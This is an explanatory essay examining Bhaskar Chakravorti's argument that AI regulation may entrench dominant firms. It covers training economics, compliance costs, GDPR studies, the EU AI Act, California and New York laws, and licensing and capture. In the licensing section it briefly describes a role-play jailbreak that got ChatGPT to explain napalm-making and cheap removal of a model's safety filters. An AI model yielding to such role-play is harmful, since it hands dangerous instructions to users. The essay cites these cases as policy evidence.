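# Bhaskar Chakravorti's argument that AI regulation could entrench incumbent monopolies

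## What Chakravorti argued, and whether AI concentrates without regulation

In an essay for the magazine Foreign Policy, "What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?" (25 January 2024), Bhaskar Chakravorti argued that laws meant to restrain the largest AI companies could add to those companies' market power. Chakravorti is dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, where he set up and chairs the research programme Digital Planet.

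The White House had issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and EU negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act that December. Chakravorti was therefore writing about rules that companies had barely begun to obey, and his essay is a forecast because nobody could yet measure their effect on competition. It rests on the claim that AI already tended towards market concentration before the rules arrived, with a few firms holding most of a market or of the inputs it needs. These incumbents, or established firms, are the largest technology companies and the leading AI developers.

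### The argument of the essay

Chakravorti begins *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* with 2023, when he thinks the AI community split into "accelerationists, doomers, and regulators". By December, he writes, "it seemed as if the accelerationists had won", because power was concentrated in a handful of Big Tech companies that were funding the most sought-after start-ups, firms were rushing out generative AI products, and the people warning of disaster were in retreat. Regulators were moving unusually fast to catch up with the accelerationists, partly because many elections were due in 2024 and they expected a surge of AI-made disinformation.

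Then comes the turn. New regulations, he says, may "inadvertently" add to the accelerationists' market power. Both the "may" and the "inadvertently" count: he describes a side effect, and he accuses nobody of rigging the rules. (The label does slide a little. Accelerationists first appear as a camp with an attitude to technology, and a few sentences later they are companies with market power.)

Chakravorti asks how regulators charged with protecting the public could make matters worse, whether an even more powerful industry now requires different regulations, and whether there are creative alternatives for safeguarding the public interest. He addresses the first question by giving reasons the industry is "already primed for concentration".

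The website The Trebuchet quoted that opening directly. The rest of this account relies on summaries, including Foreign Policy's year-end list *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. According to these summaries, he argued that a few companies already controlled the data, talent and computing power, that a patchwork of national laws and costly safety testing would burden small firms most, and that governments could push back without giving up on regulation.

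Chakravorti had made a similar argument in August 2023. In *The AI Regulation Paradox*, published in Foreign Policy, he claimed that rules protecting American democracy from disinformation could endanger democracy abroad. Social media platforms had cut their content-moderation teams, and he expected them to assign the remaining moderators to the United States and the EU, where pressure from lawmakers and profits were highest. He cited internal Facebook documents showing that 87 per cent of moderation time in 2020 went to posts from the United States, though 90 per cent of Facebook's users lived elsewhere. He proposed further American and European rules on how platforms distribute their moderators across the world. He does not argue for less regulation in either essay, despite the perverse effects he describes.

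The word "worse" in the 2024 title presupposes that AI already has a concentration problem. If AI markets were open and likely to stay that way, a modest burden on small firms would be little more than a nuisance.

### His figures from 2021

Chakravorti had been warning about concentration since July 2021, when he wrote in Wired, in *Biden's 'Antitrust Revolution' Overlooks AI—at Americans' Peril*, that a handful of companies had outsize influence over AI. His companion essay for Foreign Policy, *Big Tech's Stranglehold on Artificial Intelligence Must Be Regulated*, gives figures for talent and spending. His team's research found that the five largest American employers of AI staff (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple) had a median of about 18,000 AI employees, compared with about 2,500 for the companies ranked six to 24. He also reported that those five and Chinese giants such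 as Baidu spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI research, development and acquisitions in 2016, out of a world total of $26 billion to $39 billion. That is a share of about 77 per cent, using either the low estimates or the high ones.

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, answered the Wired essay in *Antitrust Regulators Should Not Fear “Big AI”*. He objected that the spending data were five years old and lumped together American and Chinese firms, which compete with each other. He added that the top 30 American companies held only 29 per cent of the AI patents granted between 1976 and 2018. He saw evidence that large companies had large AI workforces, but none that they had got them unfairly.

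That last objection is half right. Concentration can arise without misconduct, and Chakravorti's argument requires only that it exist. But a median headcount is a poor measure of concentration, since it leaves out start-ups and university laboratories and counts all AI staff equally. The figures were also a poor guide to which companies would lead. Of the five employers, only Google was among the three companies with the strongest public models in late 2026. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not on the 2021 list, though both grew with money from companies that were.

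### Why training costs push towards few firms

The economics behind the premise is clearest in two papers by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The papers are about foundation models, large AI models that a developer trains once on vast amounts of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. In the first version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) observed that the most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, tend towards natural monopoly.

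A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. In symbols, *C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)*, where *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity and *Q₁ + Q₂ = Q*. In the simplest case for AI, a firm pays a fixed cost *F* to train a model and a constant cost *c* for each answer the model gives. One firm then spends *F + cQ*, while two firms together spend *2F + cQ* because each has to train its own model.

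The revised version of Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) gives figures for this. The largest fixed cost is compute, the computing power used to train and run models. The paper cites an estimate that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and another that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. Running a finished model costs little by comparison. This creates economies of scale, because the training cost is spread over more uses as a model is used more. There are also economies of scope, since the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday.

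In their account, the other two inputs on Chakravorti's list, data and talent, reinforce the effect. Good public text is running short, and news sites have been blocking the programs that collect it, which favours companies with their own data, such as Google and Meta. Researchers prefer employers with enough compute for interesting work, so an entrant usually has to hire people away from the leaders and pay them extra to move.

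Another concern is vertical integration, the joining of successive stages of production under one firm or through exclusive contracts. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and puts the models into its search engine and office software. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, was also its exclusive cloud provider at the time. Korinek and Vipra worry that a firm with power at one stage could deny rivals an input or shut them out of a sales channel. They also grant that integration can lower prices, because fewer firms along the chain add a markup.

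Yet the market they described in September 2024 was fiercely competitive. A year earlier no other model had matched GPT-4, but by then 14 companies had models that surpassed its original version. In a popular ranking based on users' blind comparisons, the top model would beat the second about 52 per cent of the time and the fifth about 57 per cent. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 18 months. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, as theory predicts when sellers of near-identical goods undercut one another.

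Concentration is still a worry because early digital platforms went through the same phase. Many firms entered and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor that could raise prices, and most of them then disappeared. Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs reduce the number of AI developers the market can support, while rising demand increases it, and they do not claim to know which will grow faster. They also note that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already hired away the founders and staff of smaller developers in deals that stopped short of formal takeovers. Their paper supports Chakravorti's view that AI is under pressure to concentrate, but not the claim, if he meant it, that competition had already failed.

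### The case against natural monopoly

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib took up the question two years later in the Minnesota Law Review. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues mainly against *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found concentration within and across several layers of the AI supply chain. Goldstein and Salib's reply covers only the market for general-purpose models.

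They accept that training is expensive and use is cheap, but say that the cost of training matters only relative to demand. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and outside guesses for GPT-5 run to about $1 billion. OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. In the notation above, *F* is small compared with what customers will pay, so a second or third developer wastes little and can still earn its money back. The textbook inequality still holds, since two training runs cost more than one, but it is unimportant if *F* is as small as they say.

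The fixed cost of developing frontier models is probably larger than estimates of training cost suggest. Korinek and Vipra point out that these estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies operate at a significant loss, which they attribute to heavy investment in research and growth. But if every company must keep up that research to stay at the frontier, the research is a fixed cost too.

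Their stronger argument concerns what they call fast-following, which means building a model about as good as the leader's was some months earlier. This is cheap because training methods improve quickly and performance rises only slowly with compute, along a power law. On one estimate they cite, better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months. As an illustration of the power law, if performance grew with the tenth root of compute, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much compute, while a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still reach 79 per cent of the leader's performance.

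That argument depends mostly on the power law. Halving every eight months saves a developer who waits six months only about 40 per cent, so a billion-dollar training run would still cost about $600 million. The main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a model well ahead of GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that the figure omits the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib answer that, with the research done, anyone can now repeat the result at that price, but this is true only because DeepSeek published its methods. Fast-following depends on somebody continuing to publish, and Korinek and Vipra report that the leading laboratories had largely stopped.

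The two sides are closer on user data than their papers' titles suggest. The fear was a loop in which more users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib say that models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and its developer strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Progress then depends far more on well-designed problems and virtual environments than on records of customers' chats. Korinek and Vipra had also judged that user data were not the main source of quality gains. They worried more about a different loop, in which the laboratory with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster, widening its lead each time. If that happened, followers might stop catching up, and their past success in catching up would be weak evidence that they could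 do it again.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that no single model needs to serve everyone, because customers can tell the products apart and some pay for more than one. They add that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017 because it had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

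### The market in late 2026, layer by layer

Goldstein and Salib count roughly four sellers of frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. By late 2026 the strongest public models came from the first three. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank wary of antitrust intervention, writes in *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* that OpenAI leads among consumers and Anthropic seems to have an edge with businesses, while Google and Microsoft benefit from their existing distribution and infrastructure.

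Open-weight models are close behind. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. The best are Chinese, and Goldstein and Salib estimate that they trail the frontier by about six months. This limits what the leading companies can charge, since customers who don't need the latest performance can use an open-weight model for little or nothing.

The economist Jason Furman draws the optimistic conclusion. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), he argues that easy switching has forced companies to pass their gains on to users. He notes that the standard $20 monthly subscription has not risen in three years, although the product has improved greatly. He also cites an analysis showing that the price business users pay for performance equal to GPT-4's fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments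 by which developers bill) in late 2022 to $0.40, or about 70 per cent a year. This evidence fits what economists call a contestable market, in which the threat of entry restrains sellers even when there are only a few.

Although the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen, however, the cost of competing at the frontier has risen. Which trend matters depends on the buyer. An older model can summarise documents, but a company that wants the best available AI programmer, or a laboratory that wants help building its next model, has three or four suppliers. Prices kept low by investors' money may not last either. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in November in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Korinek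 and Vipra feared much the same shake-out.

Even Goldstein and Salib agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than the one for models. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia held 98 per cent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. In CounterPunch's *It’s Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies, says Microsoft, Amazon and Google together hold two-thirds of the world cloud market. Both figures are dated, and Google, AMD and Intel have all been trying to compete with Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib also set vertical integration aside for the sake of clarity. That is fair in an essay about models, but Chakravorti was also talking about control of compute, so they leave the strongest part of his premise largely unanswered.

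Applications, the products that other companies build on top of the models, are the layer most open to new firms. Furman calls them a "sprawling ecosystem". OpenAI began letting outsiders build customised versions of ChatGPT in November 2023, and Korinek and Vipra later counted more than a hundred thousand of them. A small firm can enter without training a model, but it depends on a supplier that may also sell a rival product. Google and Microsoft can place their own products inside software that offices already use.

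No layer has a single seller, so none is a monopoly, though Nvidia came closest in early 2024. The frontier is at most an oligopoly, a market with a few sellers. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) used that term in a draft of their article. Chakravorti's title refers to monopoly, but his opening describes a "handful" of companies, which is also an oligopoly.

His warning can still hold despite the correction. If Goldstein and Salib are right, prices stay low because newcomers and open-weight developers can follow the leaders cheaply, so a rule that made following expensive would remove the competition that restrains the leaders.

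## How compliance costs can favour large firms

A rule protects leading firms only if their competitors find it harder to follow. Foreign Policy's summary of the essay, in *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, gives two reasons why Chakravorti expected this. First, countries are writing AI laws haphazardly, creating a regulatory patchwork that small companies lack the resources to comply with. Second, the laws tend to require red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Red-teaming is expensive and requires varied expertise that start-ups rarely have.

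Both reasons depend on fixed compliance costs, the costs of obeying a rule that do not grow with a firm's size or sales.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose a company pays a common cost *F* to comply with AI rules wherever it sells, for instance for a testing team, and a further cost *f* in each of *n* jurisdictions for local lawyers, forms and reports. (In the previous section *F* was the cost of training a model. Here it is a cost of compliance.) If the company's revenue is *R*, the burden as a share of revenue is

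*(F + nf) / R*

Suppose *F* is $1 million, *f* is $0.3 million and *n* is 10. The bill is then $4 million, which is 40 per cent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million and 0.008 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. These figures are invented, but any fixed cost would take up 5,000 times as large a share of the smaller firm's revenue, because the larger firm has 5,000 times the revenue.

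In this example, most of the small firm's burden comes from rules that differ between jurisdictions. With only one jurisdiction, compliance would cost it $1.3 million, or 13 per cent of its revenue. The firm would probably not pay to comply in all ten jurisdictions. It would sell in two or three countries and leave the rest to larger rivals, and a survey of compliance spending would not count those lost sales.

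The formula omits several factors. Some costs rise with size, because a company with fifty AI products has to write fifty sets of documents, and this narrows the gap between large and small firms. Firms can also lower *F* by buying compliance services from specialists or using a regulator's free templates. Finally, revenue is a poor measure of what a start-up funded by investors can afford. A laboratory with no sales and a billion dollars in the bank has an infinite burden by this measure, even though it can easily pay for lawyers.

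### What a size threshold does

Lawmakers can spare small firms by exempting those below a threshold of compute, revenue or users. A firm then has no compliance costs until it reaches the threshold, where they jump. A $4 million compliance bill would be 0.8 per cent of revenue for a firm that just crosses a $500 million threshold, but 8 per cent for one that just crosses a $50 million threshold.

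A firm just below the threshold therefore has a reason to stay there, and that reason is much stronger when the threshold is low. If the firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs another $20 million of sales to earn back the $4 million. A firm at a $50 million threshold would have to grow by 40 per cent to do that. A firm at a $500 million threshold would have to grow by only 4 per cent, which a successful AI company might manage in weeks.

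The EU has run into this problem with its reliefs for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which a firm loses when it grows beyond 249 employees. A European Commission staff paper of November 2025 calls this a "cliff-edge", since the firm then faces the same obligations as a multinational. The staff think some firms may put off hiring to avoid it. Their remedy is to extend some reliefs to "small mid-caps", firms with 250 to 749 employees and either no more than €150 million of turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. About 38,000 companies qualify, compared with some 26 million SMEs. Firms that outgrow the new limits would still lose these reliefs, but they would be better able to absorb the added obligations.

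### The GDPR as a natural experiment

The best evidence on how digital rules affect competition comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applied to firms of nearly every size from May 2018, so economists could compare the market before and after that date.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, audience measurement and other services. According to the published version of their paper, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, websites' use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15 per cent in the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained only relative to their rivals, with a larger share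 of a smaller market.

The websites dropped the vendors, so the vendors' own legal bills were not the obvious cause. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* describes the websites as skittish. A publisher that fears liability for what its suppliers do with visitors' data will drop the obscure ones first. A rule can therefore favour large firms by making customers cautious, even where small firms could afford to comply. The formula above does not include this effect.

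Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, about seven months later. The changes persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. If websites relaxed because they saw few fines, the fading is not very reassuring, since the effects of a law that regulators do enforce would last longer, as they did among advertising vendors.

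A second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), reports much larger and longer effects. The researchers followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and find that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of supply and demand to compare the long-run market with and without the law, they concluded that it cut consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* adds that the apps became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law.

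Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group of comparable apps unaffected by the GDPR. This is a serious objection, because without a control group, the effects of other changes in the Play Store around May 2018 could be mistaken for effects of the GDPR. The researchers believe other factors may explain the results better and that the exit figures are probably too high. The study also counts apps and does not measure concentration, and a store can lose a million little-used apps without its leading firms gaining much. The halving of entry is more worrying, because nobody knows in advance which new app will succeed.

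There is some evidence that the cost of privacy compliance is heaviest at the start. The Commission's staff paper cites a survey in which privacy spending from 2021 to 2024 generally fell at companies with fewer than 250 employees, while it held steady or rose slightly at larger ones. (Some of the small companies may simply have stopped trying.)

The GDPR's effect on competition is a useful warning for AI regulation, but a poor basis for predicting what AI laws will do. The GDPR restricted an input, personal data, and the rise in concentration came mostly from vendors that used such data. A firm with plenty of its own data benefits from that kind of restriction regardless of compliance costs. The GDPR also gave small firms few exemptions, whereas several of the new AI laws exempt them entirely.

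### Where the AI rules draw their lines

The following tests determined who had to obey the main AI laws in December 2026. "Operations" are the calculations computers perform to train a model.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Size test | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with many uses | Extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Sellers and users of AI for hiring, education, credit and similar decisions | None, but simpler duties for smaller firms | 2 December 2027 |
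| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Makers of products such as medical devices | None, but simpler duties for smaller firms | 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million of revenue | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

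The AI Act regulates models separately from their uses. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Developers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements if their models are below that threshold.

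The duty that most resembles Chakravorti's red-teaming applies to the largest models. DeepSeek's V3, which followed the leading models at low cost in late 2024, is well below the compute thresholds for that duty. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Under European Commission guidance from 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

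A weakness of the EU's threshold is that it does not depend on a developer's financial resources, so a small laboratory that crosses 10²⁵ operations falls under the same article as Google. As compute gets cheaper, more small laboratories will cross the threshold unless the Commission uses its power to raise it.

Small firms are exposed to compliance costs through high-risk uses. A five-person company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system, even if it rents the underlying model from OpenAI, and no compute threshold exempts it. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for all of this.

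The cost of compliance is uncertain because the duties do not yet apply and the estimates are forecasts. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price in total. But the study behind the assessment, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. For a company with €2 million in annual revenue, the set-up cost would be 10 to 17 per cent of a year's sales.

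The Center for Data Innovation, Castro's think tank, used the larger sums to warn in 2021 that an SME with €10 million of turnover could have to pay up to €400,000. CEPS replied that firms which already have such a system would not pay for it again. Both points are fair, because the cost is modest for an established maker of medical devices but steep for a new software company. The Center is not neutral, though, since its parent organisation takes money from large technology companies.

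The EU has since conceded part of the argument. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, it acknowledges that delays in producing technical standards and establishing national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months and those on AI in regulated products by a year. According to the law firm Cooley, it did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models, or the August 2026 start of the EU AI Office's powers to enforce them.

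The Omnibus reliefs are well targeted, judged by the formula. All SMEs may now run a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to firms with fewer than ten employees. The quality management system is the largest fixed cost in the estimates. SMEs and small mid-caps may also use a shorter form for technical documentation, which the bodies that certify products must accept. eeNews Europe reports expected savings of €225 million a year from simpler documentation.

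KIBV (2026), the German AI industry association, welcomed the extension to mid-caps because companies that have just outgrown the SME limit still struggle with compliance and access to capital. Its members stand to save money, which gives it a reason to support the extension, but the Commission's staff had reached the same view. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, doubts the savings claimed for the EU's wider package of digital reforms. It calls the estimates simplistic and one-sided, and warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology giants in markets they already dominate. Chakravorti has the opposite worry, but both could be right about different rules.

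Two details of the Act help established sellers. First, a system lawfully on the market before its deadline is exempt from the new obligations until its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches its hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid costs that a rival launching in January 2028 must bear. This advantage may not last, because software changes often. The second detail, which recalls the GDPR, is that the maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide. A cautious buyer will prefer a supplier with a compliance department, so small suppliers may lose business before any regulator examines them.

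### California, New York and the attempt to override state laws

The American laws on frontier models do more than the AI Act to spare small firms. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and add a revenue test. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risk. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further duties for large developers under the New York law, including a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally.

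New York's lawmakers first passed a harsher version of the RAISE Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the final amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence, and from $30 million to $3 million for any later one. Even the original $30 million fine would have been only 0.06% of revenue for a company with $50 billion of revenue.

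The two laws do form a patchwork, but a thin one. New York wants reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Otherwise New York copied much of California's wording, so one framework should serve for both with few changes. In the formula, *f* is small for the second state, and only companies that train at the frontier pay it. (Most detailed accounts of these laws come from law firms, which sell compliance advice and have little reason to make it sound easy.)

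Small firms have more to fear from the states' other AI laws and bills. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that most state AI legislation deals with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. These rules apply based on how AI is used, so a start-up that uses AI to screen tenants in twenty states may have to read twenty statutes.

The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws for a year. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not done so either. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House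 draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A September Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

By early December, momentum had shifted away from federal preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan. None would override stronger state laws, so the patchwork of state rules remains for now.

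The June draft would have done little for start-ups, although supporters of a national standard often argue on their behalf. It would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, but those laws already exempt small developers. The ban would have freed frontier companies from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while the tenant-screening start-up would still have had to read its twenty statutes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large companies, recalls that they spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and changed their position as political power shifted.

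### Compliance next to the cost of training

For frontier developers, compliance costs little compared with training. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's original bill paired its threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a second test, $100 million of spending on compute. The hypothetical compliance cost of $4 million is 4 per cent of that sum, and 0.4 per cent of a billion-dollar training run. Compliance costs recur each year, but so do training runs. Developers also do some of the compliance work anyway, since New York accepts the "system card" that many of them already publish with a new model. Compliance costs therefore would not keep out a company that could otherwise afford to train a frontier model.

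Compliance is a larger share of training costs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the cost per operation is the same at either scale, training at that threshold costs about $10 million, and complying in one jurisdiction at the illustrative $1.3 million would add 13 per cent. That might deter a university spin-off or a small open-weight developer, the sort of competitor that keeps the leaders' prices down. The company with the hiring tool trains no model, so it has no training budget that would make its compliance costs small by comparison.

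## Licensing and regulatory capture

Chakravorti argues that AI regulation could entrench incumbent monopolies unintentionally. He does not allege regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Other writers have alleged it, many of them after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licences for powerful AI models.

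The remedy depends on why the rules burden small firms. If the burden is an oversight, lawmakers can exempt those firms, as California and New York largely did, but if large firms wanted the burden, they will lobby against the exemption.

### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it to their advantage, because a few companies organise more easily than millions of customers. Suppose a rule costs each of 250 million consumers $2 a year and passes the money to five companies. Each company gains $100 million a year, enough to justify spending heavily on lobbyists. Most consumers will never hear of the rule, and $2 a year is too little to make opposing it worth their time.

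Stigler also explained why an industry would rather control entry than receive cash. A subsidy of $500 million gives five companies $100 million each, but it attracts newcomers, and once there are fifty companies, each gets only $10 million. A rule that keeps newcomers out preserves the existing companies' gains. One of his examples was American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

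Companies can also profit from a rule that other people support for honest reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle calls such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists want to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers welcome the ban because they sell more when the shops are shut. In Reason magazine, Yandle applied the idea to Altman, whose warnings about AI supplied the moral appeal whether or not he was sincere.

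*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and have more often exploited existing rules. It predicts that a central AI regulator would attract many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities, the media and the healthcare industry. Capture by those groups would affect competition differently, because a regulator that served lawyers, for example, would obstruct every seller of legal AI, including OpenAI.

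### The case for licensing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, distinguishes licensing from registration. Registration requires a developer to tell the government what it is building. Licensing makes the activity illegal until an official has reviewed and approved an application, which gives the government, and anyone who can influence it, control over who enters the market.

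Altman proposed that an agency license the development of large-scale models and that models pass tests before release, according to the New York Times summary quoted in Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation*. He also asked for independent audits and told the senators that the rules should leave room for start-ups and open-source developers. Microsoft wanted licences for both large models and the data centres that host them, according to Guha and colleagues. Microsoft is one of the three largest sellers of cloud computing.

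A fuller case comes from Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which builds on a white paper they wrote in 2023 with a large group from universities, think tanks and industry. Markus Anderljung works on AI policy, and Anton Korinek is the economist who found that frontier models tend towards natural monopoly. They give three reasons for intervening before a model's release:

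- Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. GPT-3 had been widely available for nine months before researchers discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step.
- Safeguards fail. A user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story.
- Capabilities spread. An open model about as capable as GPT-3 appeared roughly two years later, and one study removed the safety filters from a Meta model for less than $200.

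Anderljung and Korinek suggest that companies developing the riskiest systems should have to prove their models safe enough, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. They place the burden of proof on companies rather than regulators because the industry has far more technical expertise. The same gap in expertise makes capture likely. Companies would have to give regulators information, but officials would still have to judge evidence they could not have produced themselves.

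Anderljung and Korinek expect their rules to affect only the handful of companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. They concede that the market for the most advanced systems may become more concentrated, and want governments to offset this by subsidizing smaller developers and enforcing antitrust law.

It would be too generous to treat that as a mere side effect, however.

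Cheap imitation keeps the leading AI companies' prices down, but it also spreads dangerous capabilities. A licensing agency that stopped developers from publishing a dangerous model's parameters would therefore be doing its job while also removing a competitor to those companies.

### How a licence can protect its holders

A slow licensing agency can favour incumbents. Guha and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of a given level of AI performance every eight months. At that rate, a rival could match the applicant's model for about 42 per cent of the original cost by the end of a 10.1-month review. An incumbent can sell its older models while it waits, but a start-up whose only model is under review has nothing to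 sell. Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's timelines would suit frontier models, so the real delay might be shorter. But developers update their models often, and the agency would have to decide which updates need a new licence.

The choice of standards can help incumbents too. Car regulators design crash tests to imitate real collisions, but a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Without an obvious test, an agency is likely to borrow from what the leading companies already do. Guha and colleagues observe that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for testing models before release, could easily become a licensing regime with audits. Anthropic would then have little to change, while a newcomer with different methods would have to adopt Anthropic's or persuade officials that its own were as good.

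The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Thing About AI I Am Worried About*, expects licensing to change what start-ups aim for. He argues that a successful start-up could either go through the licensing process or sell itself to a company that already had a licence, and that the difficulty of getting one would lower the sale price. He sees the same pattern in biotechnology, where small firms often sell themselves to pharmaceutical companies that know how to deal with the FDA.

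Much of the evidence for these fears comes from medicine. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, a study in which new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from incumbents, and research linking doctors' lobbying to stricter occupational licensing. The drug figure includes research and failed trials, so it greatly overstates the cost of approval alone. Guha and colleagues also cite studies in which licensing improved the quality of health care in previously unregulated occupations.

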